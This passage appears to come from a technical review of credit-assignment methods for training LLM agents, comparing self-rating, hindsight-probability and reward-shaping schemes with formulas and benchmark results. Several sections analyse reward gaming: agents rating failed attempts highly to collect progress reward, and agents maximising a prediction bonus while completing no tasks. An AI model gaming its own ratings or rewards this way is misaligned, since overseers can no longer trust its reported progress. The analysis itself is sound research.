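Unlike RePro, this variant rewards the level of the estimate rather than its rise. An agent that reports 90% at five consecutive steps collects 0.9 five times, before discounting. If only rises were rewarded, the repeated reports would earn nothing further. The number of steps could therefore affect the reward more on ALFWorld, which allows 50 steps, than on WebShop, which allows 15. That may be why the largest loss occurred on ALFWorld, but the 7B model gained there, so step count can't be the whole explanation. The variant also lacks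 the hindsight revision, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hindsight from the effect of rewarding rises.

### One score for the whole attempt

RetroAgent, the system by Zhang and colleagues, gives every step of an attempt the same bonus:

max(0, φ − Φ)

Here φ is the fraction of subtasks that the model judges complete, and Φ, which starts at 0, is the highest average success rate of any earlier group on the same task.

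Suppose a delivery job has four subtasks, and one failed attempt completes three of them while another completes one. In the agent's first group of eight attempts at the job, these failures earn bonuses of 0.75 and 0.25. If two of the eight attempts succeed, Φ rises to 0.25, and the same two performances would later earn 0.5 and 0. Once a group has averaged 75% success, neither would earn a bonus. The bonuses therefore help the agent distinguish between its failures while successes are rare, and they shrink as successes become common.

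Zhang and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for improved capability. But it is calculated by subtracting Φ, the share of attempts that succeeded, from φ, the share of subtasks completed in one attempt, and these measure different things. An agent that succeeds half the time gets no bonus for a failed attempt that completed half the subtasks, even if its earlier failures completed far fewer. Φ works more as a way to phase out the bonus as the success rate rises than as a record of earlier progress.

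The code adds the bonus to the outcome reward and assigns the total, R, to every step. The return used to compare attempts is then

R · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^{T−1})

so of two successes with the same R, the longer has the larger return. With γ = 0.95, a five-step success counts for 4.5 R and a ten-step success for 8.0 R.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, including MineSweeper, in which the agent has to locate hidden mines from numerical clues. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over three runs:

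| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| RetroAgent, rater told the outcome | 91.7 | 78.9 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| RetroAgent, rater trained to predict the outcome | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |

Besides awarding bonuses, the full system has the agent write lessons from its attempts, store them, and receive relevant ones in half of its later training attempts. In WebShop experiments that tested these parts separately, computing returns with the formula above, without any bonus, raised GRPO from 66.9% to 74.7%. Adding the bonus raised it to 79.7%. The larger part of the improvement over plain GRPO therefore came from changing how returns were computed, which involved no ratings.

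Another control kept the bonus formula but replaced φ with the actual outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The success rate was 75.0%, almost the same as with no bonus. This fits the mechanism, because a bonus based on the outcome is zero for every failure. Information about partial progress therefore raised the success rate by 4.7 points, close to what the labels added in *AgentEvolver* and the revised estimates added in RePro. The standard deviation between runs was about 3 points, so this difference is slightly less than twice its standard error.

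Lessons scored 78.6% without the bonus and 78.9% with it, so the gains from the two did not add together. Only the variant that also trained the model to predict its outcomes scored higher, at 82.3%. In a replication with Llama-3.1-8B, that variant did better on WebShop and MineSweeper but worse on ALFWorld and Sokoban, where Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning to reflect interfered with learning to act.

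### Explanations without a number

*Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that fixes software bugs needs numerical ratings. After each attempt, the same model reads a shortened record of the attempt, the patch it submitted, and the test results, then writes four explanations. It is prompted to identify a decision that mattered, give the evidence for or against it, correct it if it was wrong, and describe when the lesson applies.

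The training code then adjusts the model to make these explanations more probable:

Loss = −(1/N) · Σ log π(y_j | record, y_1 … y_{j−1})

Here y_j is the j-th token of an explanation, and the sum covers all N explanation tokens in the batch. The recorded actions are part of the input, but the loss does not train the model to repeat them. The formula has no reward term, and explanations of failures count as much as explanations of successes. The agent doesn't see the explanations in later attempts, so they can affect its behaviour only through the changed weights. This is possible because the same weights produce both explanations and actions.

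On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved 44.2% before training. It solved 49.2% after 20 updates on explanations, compared with 48.0% after 40 updates of GRPO. The gap is six problems, well within the margin of error, but training on explanations was much faster. It reached 49.0% after 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. A 9-billion-parameter model solved 58.8% with explanations and 55.8% with GRPO. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO solved 25.3%, and the figure for explanations is 26.8% in the paper's abstract but 29.0% in its results.

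Withholding the final test verdict from the explaining model made no difference. The result after 20 updates was again 49.2%. Light and colleagues suggest that the record already contains enough evidence, including the results of tests the agent ran itself. Programming tools report errors as they occur, so the finding may not hold for tasks where the agent sees little feedback before the end.

The explanations seem to have assigned credit to individual actions even though nobody asked for ratings. Light and colleagues had another model, GPT-6 Astra, judge which turns in a fixed set of earlier attempts were correct, then checked whether training had made each turn more or less probable. After ten updates on explanations, 32% of the correct turns and 21% of the incorrect ones had become more probable. After ten updates of GRPO, which gives every action in an attempt the same credit, the figures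 were 44% and 45%.

It is less certain how much the content of the explanations matters. The model reached 47.0% on SWE-bench Verified when trained to imitate its own attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It reached 46.0% when trained on critiques written by another model, and 47.4% when trained on explanations from a frozen copy of the original model. Each rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences are too small to establish that explanations by the current model are better than these alternatives, though they may be.

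The prompt's content influenced how the agent worked. When the prompt asked how a successful attempt could have been more direct, later attempts used 13% fewer turns. The success rate during that part of training was 58.4%, compared with 61.6% with the standard prompt.

Explanations can also provide a training signal when every attempt in a group fails, which leaves GRPO with none. The researchers chose single problems that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75% on one problem and 3.29% on another. A model with those success rates would still fail 64 times in a row with probabilities of about 32% and 12%, so the starting rates may not have been zero. The evidence of learning is stronger for the second problem, because its success rate rose further, to 4.5% after 60 updates.

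An agent can therefore improve from hindsight without rating any action numerically, but it loses a way to decide how much each judgement should count. In the loss above, tokens from mistaken and correct explanations have the same weight, and no outcome reward corrects for this. The average training reward, which this method records but does not use, peaked after about 18 updates and had fallen from 0.56 to 0.48 by update 40. Light and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to increasingly repetitive explanations.

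An explanation also doesn't provide an action value, a number that one can compare directly with how often the action succeeds or subtract a baseline from. This study suggests that the policy can improve without such a number. Estimating how good an action was still requires one, which the agent has to state or the training code has to extract from the model's behaviour.

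## Can a change in the agent's own probabilities serve as the rating?

A language model gives a probability to every action it could take, so the training code can get a rating without asking the model for one. The code computes the probability of the action the agent took, adds information about what happened later, and computes the probability again. Suppose the delivery agent takes route A with probability 0.5. If reading the record of a trip raises that probability to 0.6, the increase is a favourable rating of A.

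The model doesn't have to use a rating scale consistently, because it never outputs a number. This rating also takes less compute than a written judgement, because scoring existing text takes one pass through the network, whereas writing takes one pass per token. It is still unclear whether the increase in probability measures how much the action improved the chance of success.

### Turning a comment into an advantage

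RICL, the method in *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models*, obtains the second probability by adding written advice to the acting model's prompt. A language model called the reflector writes the advice for one situation after reading what happened next. In one example, it advised picking up a green key immediately instead of walking towards a grey box. The code then records the new probability π′(a | s) of every action available in that situation.

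RICL converts these probabilities into advantages using a standard result about cautious policy improvement. Suppose an agent wants to increase its expected advantage but pays a penalty, with weight β, for departing from its old policy π₀. Its best new policy is

π′(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · exp(Adv(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. RICL assumes that the advice changed the policy in this way and solves for the advantage:

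Adv(s, a) = β · [log(π′(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) + log Z(s)]

The code averages this estimate over several attempts. The term log Z(s) is the same for every action in a situation, and we can find it because advantages must average zero under the policy. Suppose the probability of action A rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of action B falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The log ratios are then +0.18 and −0.22. Adding 0.02 to both so that they average zero gives +0.20 and −0.20, which are the true advantages if β is 1.

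Blunter advice might raise A's probability to 0.95. The same formula then gives advantages of +1.47 and −1.47, which are impossible in a task where every return is 0 or 1. The size of the estimate therefore depends on how strongly the model reacts to advice as well as on how good the action was. Changing β can correct the average strength of the reaction, but not differences in emphasis between comments.

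### Some reward, but not necessarily the task's

The RICL paper proves a theorem to justify reading the log ratio as an advantage. For any two policies that give every action a non-zero probability, there is a reward function under which the log ratio is proportional to the original policy's advantage.

To construct such a reward function, we can shift the log ratios in each situation so that they average zero under π₀, then use each action's shifted log ratio as its reward. The expected reward under π₀ is then zero at every step, so every situation has a value of zero. An action's advantage therefore equals its immediate reward, the shifted log ratio.

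The theorem applies to any pair of policies, even if the second follows bad advice. If a mistaken comment makes the agent prefer B by 60 to 40, there is a reward function under which B has an advantage of +0.20. That reward function might suit an agent rewarded for avoiding tolls, but the delivery agent is rewarded for arriving on time. The theorem shows that the log ratios are consistent with some goal, but only measurement can show whether they are consistent with the task's goal.

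### About ten attempts instead of a thousand

The experimenters made that measurement in a corridor of ten cells, with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right. The corridor is small enough to calculate the true advantages exactly. They estimated the advantages from sampled attempts, either by averaging returns or with RICL, and converted each set of estimates into a policy. They measured the error as that policy's divergence from the one the true advantages produce. RICL needed about 10 attempts to reach an accuracy that averaging reached with about 1,000, and its error varied less across eight trials.

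A language model starts with prior knowledge, such as that locked doors need keys, whereas averaging starts with none. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of information gained in the ten attempts. In an environment with unusual rules, the same knowledge could bias the estimates, and further attempts might not remove the bias.

The corridor also provides evidence that probabilities can capture something stated judgements miss. When the experimenters asked a language model to name the critical state in each of 1,000 attempts, it named the moment when the agent took the key. It missed an earlier state in which the agent should have headed for the key but often didn't. RICL identified both. Recognising the earlier state requires knowing how the agent usually behaves. The prompt for the direct question included this information, but the model did not use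 it. A log ratio reflects it automatically, because advice can hardly raise the probability of an action the agent already takes almost every time.

Advice was also more useful for the attempt that prompted it. Llama-3.1-8B served as both actor and reflector in 1,000 attempts at a navigation task from BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks described in text. Accuracy, measured as the probability of choosing an expert's action, was 7.2% higher when the model applied advice to the attempt it had just reviewed than to a different attempt.

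### Training on the updated probabilities

The full training method, RICOL, moves the policy only part of the way towards the advised one. Its target is proportional to

π₀(a | s)^(1−α) · π′(a | s)^α

With α = 0.5, advice that raises route A from 0.5 to 0.9 produces a target of 0.75.

On four BabyAI tasks, RICOL performed about as well as PPO with far fewer environment steps. It used roughly a tenth as many steps as PPO with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and a fiftieth as many as PPO with a small network trained from scratch. But on the two longer tasks, RICOL took almost ten hours to train on two GPUs, while the small network took less than four hours on one.

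Training on whole-attempt rewards alone was competitive only on the navigation task, where the untrained model already succeeded 25% of the time. This suggests that step-level advice matters most when successes are rare.

The main benchmark is weaker evidence for self-rating, because the agent was Llama-3.2-3B but a different model, GPT-4o mini, supplied the judgements as the reflector. The agent ended up with higher success rates than GPT-4o mini achieved when playing the tasks itself, so it did more than copy the reflector. The final results also reflect a second stage of training, which replaced the estimated advantages with real rewards from the environment.

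A separate experiment tested how much inaccurate feedback RICOL could tolerate. The experimenters replaced the reflector's advice with a fixed sentence telling the agent to keep or change its previous action, then randomly flipped some of these instructions. The agent still learned when only 70% of the instructions were correct, compared with the 50% expected from random feedback.

Random errors are relatively harmless because they cancel out. At 70% accuracy, correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 40 percentage points, so the average update is in the right direction, at about 40% of full strength. A rater that misunderstands a situation makes the same mistake each time, and more attempts reinforce it. The experiment covers one task with hand-written verdicts, and doesn't show that RICOL would tolerate a rater that is systematically wrong 30% of the time.

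### Putting the ending in the prompt

RICL has to compute a probability for every available action, which is feasible with the four actions in the corridor or the six in BabyAI. HCAPO, the system in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scores only the action that the agent took, so the action can be free text. It also dispenses with the comment. The code puts the successful final state in the acting model's prompt and measures how probable the recorded action is with that ending in view. For an attempt of T steps with outcome R, the intended credit is

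Q^H_t = ρ_t · γ^(T−t) · R, with ρ_t = h(a_t | s_t, ending) / π(a_t | s_t)

HCAPO's calculation resembles Harutyunyan and colleagues' formula for action values, but it averages over different attempts. The original formula gives 0.9 for route A because it averages over all trips from the fork, including those that took B. HCAPO multiplies each attempt's return by the ratio for the action that attempt took. Trips by A arrive on time 90% of the time, so their average credit is 0.9 × 1.286 = 1.16. The average credit for trips by B is 0.5 × 0.714 = 0.36.

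In a success-or-failure task, where the ratio after a success is Q/V, HCAPO's average is Q²/V. This average ranks the actions in a situation correctly but exaggerates the gap between them, from 0.4 to 0.8 in this example. It is also not an action value, because it reaches 1.16 here and a probability of success can't exceed 1.

The code departs further from the formula, because it never computes π. It first calculates a score for each action from its n tokens y_1 … y_n:

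p^H_t = exp[(1 / 5n) · Σ log π(y_j | earlier tokens, s_t, ending)]

It then divides this score by the average score of all steps in the same attempt and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. The paper justifies the substitution by noting that π is the average of the hindsight probabilities over all possible endings. That is true for one action in one situation, but the code averages over different actions in different situations, all with the same ending.

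The difference matters when some steps are more predictable than others. For example, a successful attempt might consist of two one-token actions. One is routine, with a probability of 0.98 whether or not the model knows the ending. The other is the choice of route A, whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.643 when the model knows the ending. The correct ratios are 1 for the routine step and 1.286 for the choice of route, but HCAPO's weights are 1.04 and 0.96, so the step that mattered gets less credit because it was harder to predict.

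HCAPO standardises the hindsight credit across the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, a mask sets negative hindsight credit to zero, so that hindsight can't penalise a step that was part of a success. In failed attempts R is 0, so the credit before standardisation is also 0, whatever the model's probabilities. Hindsight scores therefore distinguish between steps only in successful attempts, where they add credit to some steps, and they can't identify the step that made an attempt fail.

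With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised success over GRPO from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. It beat GiGPO, which uses no hindsight scores, by only 1.0 points on WebShop and 0.6 on ALFWorld, and both gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. Averaging each step's credit with that of the next step raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9%. The paper introduced this smoothing because the model gave high scores to a final action such as cleaning an object, but sometimes gave low scores to the earlier steps that made it possible, such as walking and opening containers.

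Increasing the weight of the hindsight term from 0 to 1 steadily raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success on ALFWorld, from 72.8% to 87.0%. But this term also contains the discount γ = 0.95, which favours short successes even if every hindsight ratio is 1. The discounted return at the first step is 0.81 for a five-step success and 0.49 for a fifteen-step one, a larger relative gap than the one between the lowest and highest permitted ratios. On WebShop, HCAPO's agents finished in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. The paper attributes this reduction to hindsight suppressing redundant actions, but discounting could have produced at least part of it. The ablations don't include a run with every ratio fixed at 1, which would separate the two effects.

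### Scoring the action with and without the ending

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) adds the missing denominator. It scores each recorded action twice, once in its original context and once with the final observation in the prompt, and divides the second score by the first. It then divides this ratio by the attempt's average ratio. In the two-step example, the routine action gets a weight of 0.875 and the choice of route A gets 1.125, so the decision that mattered now receives more credit.

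The code again limits the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies it by the discounted return. Like GiGPO, it then compares the result with the results for other actions the agent took after nearly identical observations. It keeps HCAPO's mask and smoothing.

An ablation on WebShop with the 1.5B model supports the correction. Weighting returns by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8% success, and the full method gave 79.4%. The 3.7-point difference is only moderately larger than the standard deviation of 2.7 between RELACE's runs. Another variant weighted the return of the action being assessed but compared it with unweighted returns. Its success peaked at 60.9%, well below GiGPO's 73.8%, so the harm from an inconsistent comparison can exceed the benefit of the hindsight weights.

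RELACE's overall lead over GiGPO is harder to attribute to hindsight, because RELACE uses a discount factor of 0.6 per step and the GiGPO baseline uses 0.95. If two attempts pass through the same situation and one succeeds a step sooner, RELACE's discount makes the faster attempt's return 1.67 times as large. The highest hindsight weight is only 1.5 times the lowest, so finishing one step earlier can outweigh any difference in the model's assessment.

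The recorded scores also suggest that the model is not estimating a true hindsight distribution. Each action is scored given the ending that actually followed it, so exact hindsight probabilities would on average be at least as high as the original ones. For the trips from the fork, the average probability of the chosen road rises from 0.5 to about 0.6. In RELACE's training on WebShop, however, the recorded actions looked much less likely once the model was given the ending. The average hindsight score per token was 0.24 over the first ten training steps, while the original score averaged 0.92 over the first fifty.

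The wording of the prompt may explain the drop. The hindsight prompt replaces the shopping request with an instruction to reach a particular page, without telling the model that the attempt succeeded, so the model is scoring the action as part of a different task. Dividing by the attempt's average removes a drop that affects all steps equally, but not one that affects some steps more than others. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the weights as measuring relevance to the outcome, not causal contribution.

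### Counting successes instead of asking the model

Zhu and colleagues' GraphHCA system estimates the same hindsight ratio by counting outcomes across a group of attempts, without using the model's probabilities.

The code rates each situation by averaging over the continuations it has observed. When Zhu and colleagues used the best observed continuation instead, success on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. With the best-continuation rating, a single lucky success can make a situation look promising even if the agent usually fails from there.

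The following table compares the three systems, with success rates in per cent. GRPO and GiGPO appear three times because the papers report different results for them.

| Method and comparison | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, HCAPO paper | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, HCAPO paper | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 68.5 | 91.4 | 73.8 |
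| GRPO, RELACE paper | 77.9 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO, RELACE paper | 90.9 | 73.8 | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| RELACE | 96.4 | 79.4 | 97.7 | 82.3 |
| GRPO, GraphHCA paper | 71.1 | 64.1 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO, GraphHCA paper | 89.5 | 74.2 | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 82.4 |

HCAPO scores 73.8% on WebShop with the 7B model, which is below the GRPO results in both later papers. Its 7.7-point gain on WebShop may therefore reflect a weak baseline, which the HCAPO paper took from earlier work. The gain on ALFWorld is more credible because HCAPO beats every reported GRPO result there by at least 8 points.

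GraphHCA and RELACE are within two points of each other in every column, so reading the ending with a language model has no clear advantage on these benchmarks over counting which situations led to success. Counting is also much faster. It took about 0.06% of each training iteration's time, compared with roughly 8% for hindsight scoring in HCAPO and RELACE.

Counting depends on different attempts reaching the same situations, as they often do in a simulated house or shop. A language model can score an action in a situation that occurred only once, so its probabilities could be more useful than counts on open-ended tasks. RELACE doesn't use this ability, because it gives an action step-level credit only if another action in the batch followed a matching observation.

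Zhu and colleagues also prove that the average log ratio under the agent's policy is never positive, even when the hindsight probabilities are exact. At the fork, the log ratios after a success are +0.25 for A and −0.34 for B, which average −0.04. A training rule that used them unchanged would treat the agent's typical choice as slightly bad. GraphHCA avoids this by standardising the credits among actions from the same situation, and RICL by adding log Z(s).

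### When probabilities track success

The same idea applies to individual tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, then add feedback such as an error message to the prompt and recompute the probability of each token of the answer. Each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was not to include n. The recomputed probabilities dropped where the code included n.

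On competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. For science questions and tool use, the environment gave no written feedback, so the researchers showed the model a successful answer from the same group instead. Accuracy across these tasks was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

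Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, examined when such changes in probability correspond to success. They start from a case in which the correspondence is exact. If q₁ is the probability of an action given eventual success and q₀ its probability given failure, then

log(q₁ / q₀) = logit P(success | s, a) − logit P(success | s)

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). For route A, both sides equal 1.35, and for B they equal −0.85, so the score ranks the roads correctly. The guarantee requires q₁ and q₀ to be the true conditional probabilities. Prompting a model with a helpful explanation and then with a misleading one produces a ratio of the same form, but the two texts may also differ in length, format or the numbers they mention.

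Nguyen and colleagues tested this kind of ratio with gpt-oss-20b on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They averaged the token scores over each answer. A randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one with probability 0.505, essentially chance. Five ways of adding the scores to training produced accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%, while training on outcomes alone reached 64.2%.

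One possible cause was that the judge had written each explanation after reading the answer it was used to score, so the score could reflect agreement between the answer and its own description. But using explanations written for a different answer to the same problem did not consistently help. The tenth of tokens where the model was most unsure what to write next also received 57–71% of the total credit or blame. Uncertainty about wording can produce large changes in probability at tokens that have no effect on the result.

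The results were much better on biology questions, where the model saw the correct answer. The score ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one with a probability between 0.81 and 0.92, and training improved accuracy by 26.8–28.0% over the starting model. But in Hübotter and colleagues' own experiments on biology with the same model, five hours of training on probability changes gave 56.8% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for GRPO. A score can therefore track success well and still be no better for training than the outcome.

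Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking whether scores separate successes from failures before training on them. The check is an easy way to spot possible problems, and it agreed with the training results in these two experiments. But a score can fail it and still rank individual tokens correctly, although they argue otherwise. Their own theory allows a score to rank the options in each situation correctly while containing an offset that varies between situations, and those offsets can hide the difference between successes and failures when the code averages over an answer. Passing the check doesn't establish that a score ranks tokens correctly, since a high average could come entirely from the tokens that state the final answer.

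The rating also depends on what the model is shown in hindsight. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) argues that showing only a short final answer does not produce the ideal credit, which would favour a token exactly when it raises the chance of success. An answer of 42, for example, gives little information about which line of reasoning leads to it. Exact hindsight probabilities would avoid this problem, but *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) notes that estimating them requires either trying alternative tokens from the same point or training another model.

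Some methods therefore give the probability change a smaller role. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) uses it only to set the size of each token's update, while the outcome determines whether the token is reinforced or discouraged. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses it to choose where to collect more evidence. When a turn appears to have lowered the chance of success, the agent returns to just before that turn and tries something else. An external check then evaluates both continuations, so a misleading probability wastes an attempt but doesn't determine which action is rated better.

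## How should ratings be combined with outcomes?

Training maximises the combined total, so adding a rating to the outcome reward can change which behaviour is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 case in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around its starting point because it earned the reward again on every lap.

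### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of bonus never has this effect. It uses a potential Φ(s), a number attached to each situation, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, moving back costs as much as moving forward earned, so a full circle earns nothing.

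The proof adds up the bonuses from step t to the end of the attempt, N steps later:

[γ·Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s_{t+2}) − Φ(s_{t+1})] + … = γ^N·Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_t)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final situation has a potential of zero, the bonuses total −Φ(s_t), whatever the agent does after step t. For every policy, therefore,

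Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where Q′ and V′ include the bonuses. Both fall by the same amount, so the advantages don't change and the best action remains the best.

Suppose a rater wrongly believes that route B is better and assigns potentials of 0.5 at the fork, 0.6 on route A and 0.9 on route B. With γ = 1, the bonus is 0.1 for choosing A and 0.4 for choosing B. At the end of the trip the potential drops to zero, which adds a bonus of −0.6 after A and −0.9 after B. The bonuses total −0.5 on either route, so the action values fall to 0.4 for A and 0 for B, and A is still ahead by 0.4.

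The potential must depend only on the situation. If it also depended on the action, the total would be −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions and so changes their ranking. The potential can still change during training, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this to keep improving its potential as the agent learns.

In tasks that end, the final potential also has to be zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one worth 0 and the other 100. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second 10, the undiscounted totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the worse ending.

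Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the theorem to a language model that scores each situation for progress. They conclude that wrong scores can slow learning but can't change which policies are best. Their proof assumes a task that never ends, in which discounting makes the final term vanish. They also tested a task with three situations, and the best policy stayed the same with potentials up to 20 times as large as the reward. That task has only one ending, so the test doesn't cover a case like Grześ's.

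### Self-rated progress as a potential

RePro rewards the agent for rises in revised progress, which resembles this kind of shaping. But the rises add up to the last estimate minus the first, and RePro doesn't set the last estimate to zero, so the agent earns more if it rates its final position higher. A failed purchase that the agent rates at 100% earns about as much progress reward as a successful one.

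RePro also omits the factor γ from the bonus, although it discounts its step-level returns. With γ = 0.95, a rise in the estimate at the first step counts 1.6 times as much as an equal rise at the tenth. Ma and colleagues also have the agent revise its estimates after reading the whole attempt and its outcome, so the same page can receive different estimates in different attempts. The theorem doesn't apply because the estimate doesn't depend only on the situation.

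Rewarding the agent at every step for the level of a rating departs further from the theorem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay their completion. Ma and colleagues rewarded the agent this way in the variant that used each online estimate as a step reward.

If RePro's reward were changed to satisfy the theorem, it would no longer affect comparisons between whole attempts. All attempts in a GRPO group start from the same situation, so their bonuses would all total −Φ(s_1), and subtracting the group's mean would cancel them. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses shaping with GRPO and sets the potential of the question to zero. The bonuses then add up to the score of the final response, which must be zero in Grześ's analysis.

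Shaping can still help when the code gives each step its own return. The shaped return from step t is Z_t − Φ(s_t), so the potential Φ acts as a baseline and can reduce noise, especially if Φ(s_t) is close to the value of s_t.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers algorithms that store an estimate of each action's value. It shows that starting those estimates at the potential leads to the same updates as adding the shaping bonus to the reward. If the potential is the agent's own rating, that rating serves as a first guess, which outcomes gradually correct. An agent can therefore use self-ratings as value estimates without making high ratings part of its goal.

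### Small bonuses in groups that all fail

RePro's bonuses are small compared with its outcome reward, but this limits their influence only when a group contains both successful and failed attempts.

Suppose all eight deliveries in a group fail, but four earn a progress bonus of 0.03 and four earn 0.07. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and +1. Making the bonuses a hundred times smaller gives the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

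*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested a bonus with this property. At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, and a rule checked the prediction. The bonus was 0.1 times the change in accuracy from the previous step, so it could total at most 0.1 per attempt, while success on ALFWorld earned 10. Training still collapsed in all eleven runs that kept both the bonus and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

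Lowering the weight of the bonus didn't help. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, final success rates were between 0% and 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of training without the bonus. No version of the bonus measurably beat the corresponding baseline on ALFWorld or WebShop.

The bonus rewarded predictions that a rule could check, so the experiment doesn't show that self-ratings have the same effect. RePro's training improved its agents, which suggests that the type of rating matters too. But an agent may find it even easier to influence its own ratings than the accuracy of its predictions, so a small coefficient is not enough protection.

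One remedy is to apply the weight after standardising, as *AgentEvolver* does, so a weight of 0.1 still reduces the labels tenfold when every attempt fails.

### Ratings in place of missing outcomes

Checking the outcome of every attempt is sometimes impractical. If a person has to confirm each delivery, for example, the training team may have 100 checked attempts and 1,000 unchecked ones. The team could use the agent's ratings for the unchecked attempts, but any bias in those ratings would also be in their average.

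Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the checked cases to correct that bias. Let f be the rating, Y the outcome, N the number of unchecked attempts and n the number of checked ones. The estimated success rate is

(average f on the N unchecked attempts) + (average of Y − f on the n checked attempts)

Suppose the ratings average 0.85 on the unchecked attempts and 0.84 on the checked attempts, but only 69% of the checked attempts succeeded. The ratings on the checked attempts are too high by 0.15 on average, and subtracting this from 0.85 gives a corrected estimate of 0.70. If the checked attempts are a random sample and the rater works the same way on both sets, this correction removes the bias on average, however large it is.

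The correction can still add noise. The standard error is

√[var(Y − f)/n + var(f)/N]

When the true success rate is 0.7, the outcomes have a variance of 0.21. If the ratings vary equally and have correlation ρ with the outcomes, then var(Y − f) = 0.42 · (1 − ρ). The table also includes a version that gives the ratings a weight λ:

| Method | Standard error, ρ = 0.8 | Standard error, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
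| 100 outcomes alone | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Ratings with full weight | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| Ratings with the best weight | 0.030 | 0.044 |

Using ratings at full weight helps in this example only if the correlation is above 0.55. Below that, the noise in the correction outweighs the benefit of the extra attempts.

*PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by multiplying every rating by λ, both in the average and in the correction. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, and setting λ = 0 leaves the ratings out. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that the best weight is closely related to the correlation ρ between ratings and outcomes. Here it is ρ/(1 + n/N), or 0.73 for the better ratings and 0.27 for the worse ones. With those weights, the estimates are as precise as estimates from about 239 and 109 checked attempts alone. In practice λ is estimated from the data, so it is uncertain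 when there are few checked attempts.

This method requires the rater to rate attempts without seeing their outcomes. If the rater knows the outcomes of the checked attempts, it can match its ratings to them, which reduces the average gap to about zero. The estimate for the unchecked attempts then stays at 0.85, and the small gap makes it look precise. Retrospective ratings are suitable only if the rater reviews both sets with the outcomes hidden. The agent also must not have trained on the checked attempts, since it might rate those more accurately than the others.

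An unbiased estimate of the overall success rate doesn't guarantee an unbiased comparison between actions. Suppose the rater gives route A 0.85 and route B 0.75, and the agent takes each equally often. The ratings average 0.80, and the outcomes average 0.10 lower. Subtracting 0.10 from both ratings gives 0.75 and 0.65, so the estimated difference between the routes is still 0.10, while the true difference is 0.40. Correcting each route separately fixes this, but each correction uses only about 50 checked trips. In a task with thousands of possible situations, most would have no checked attempts.

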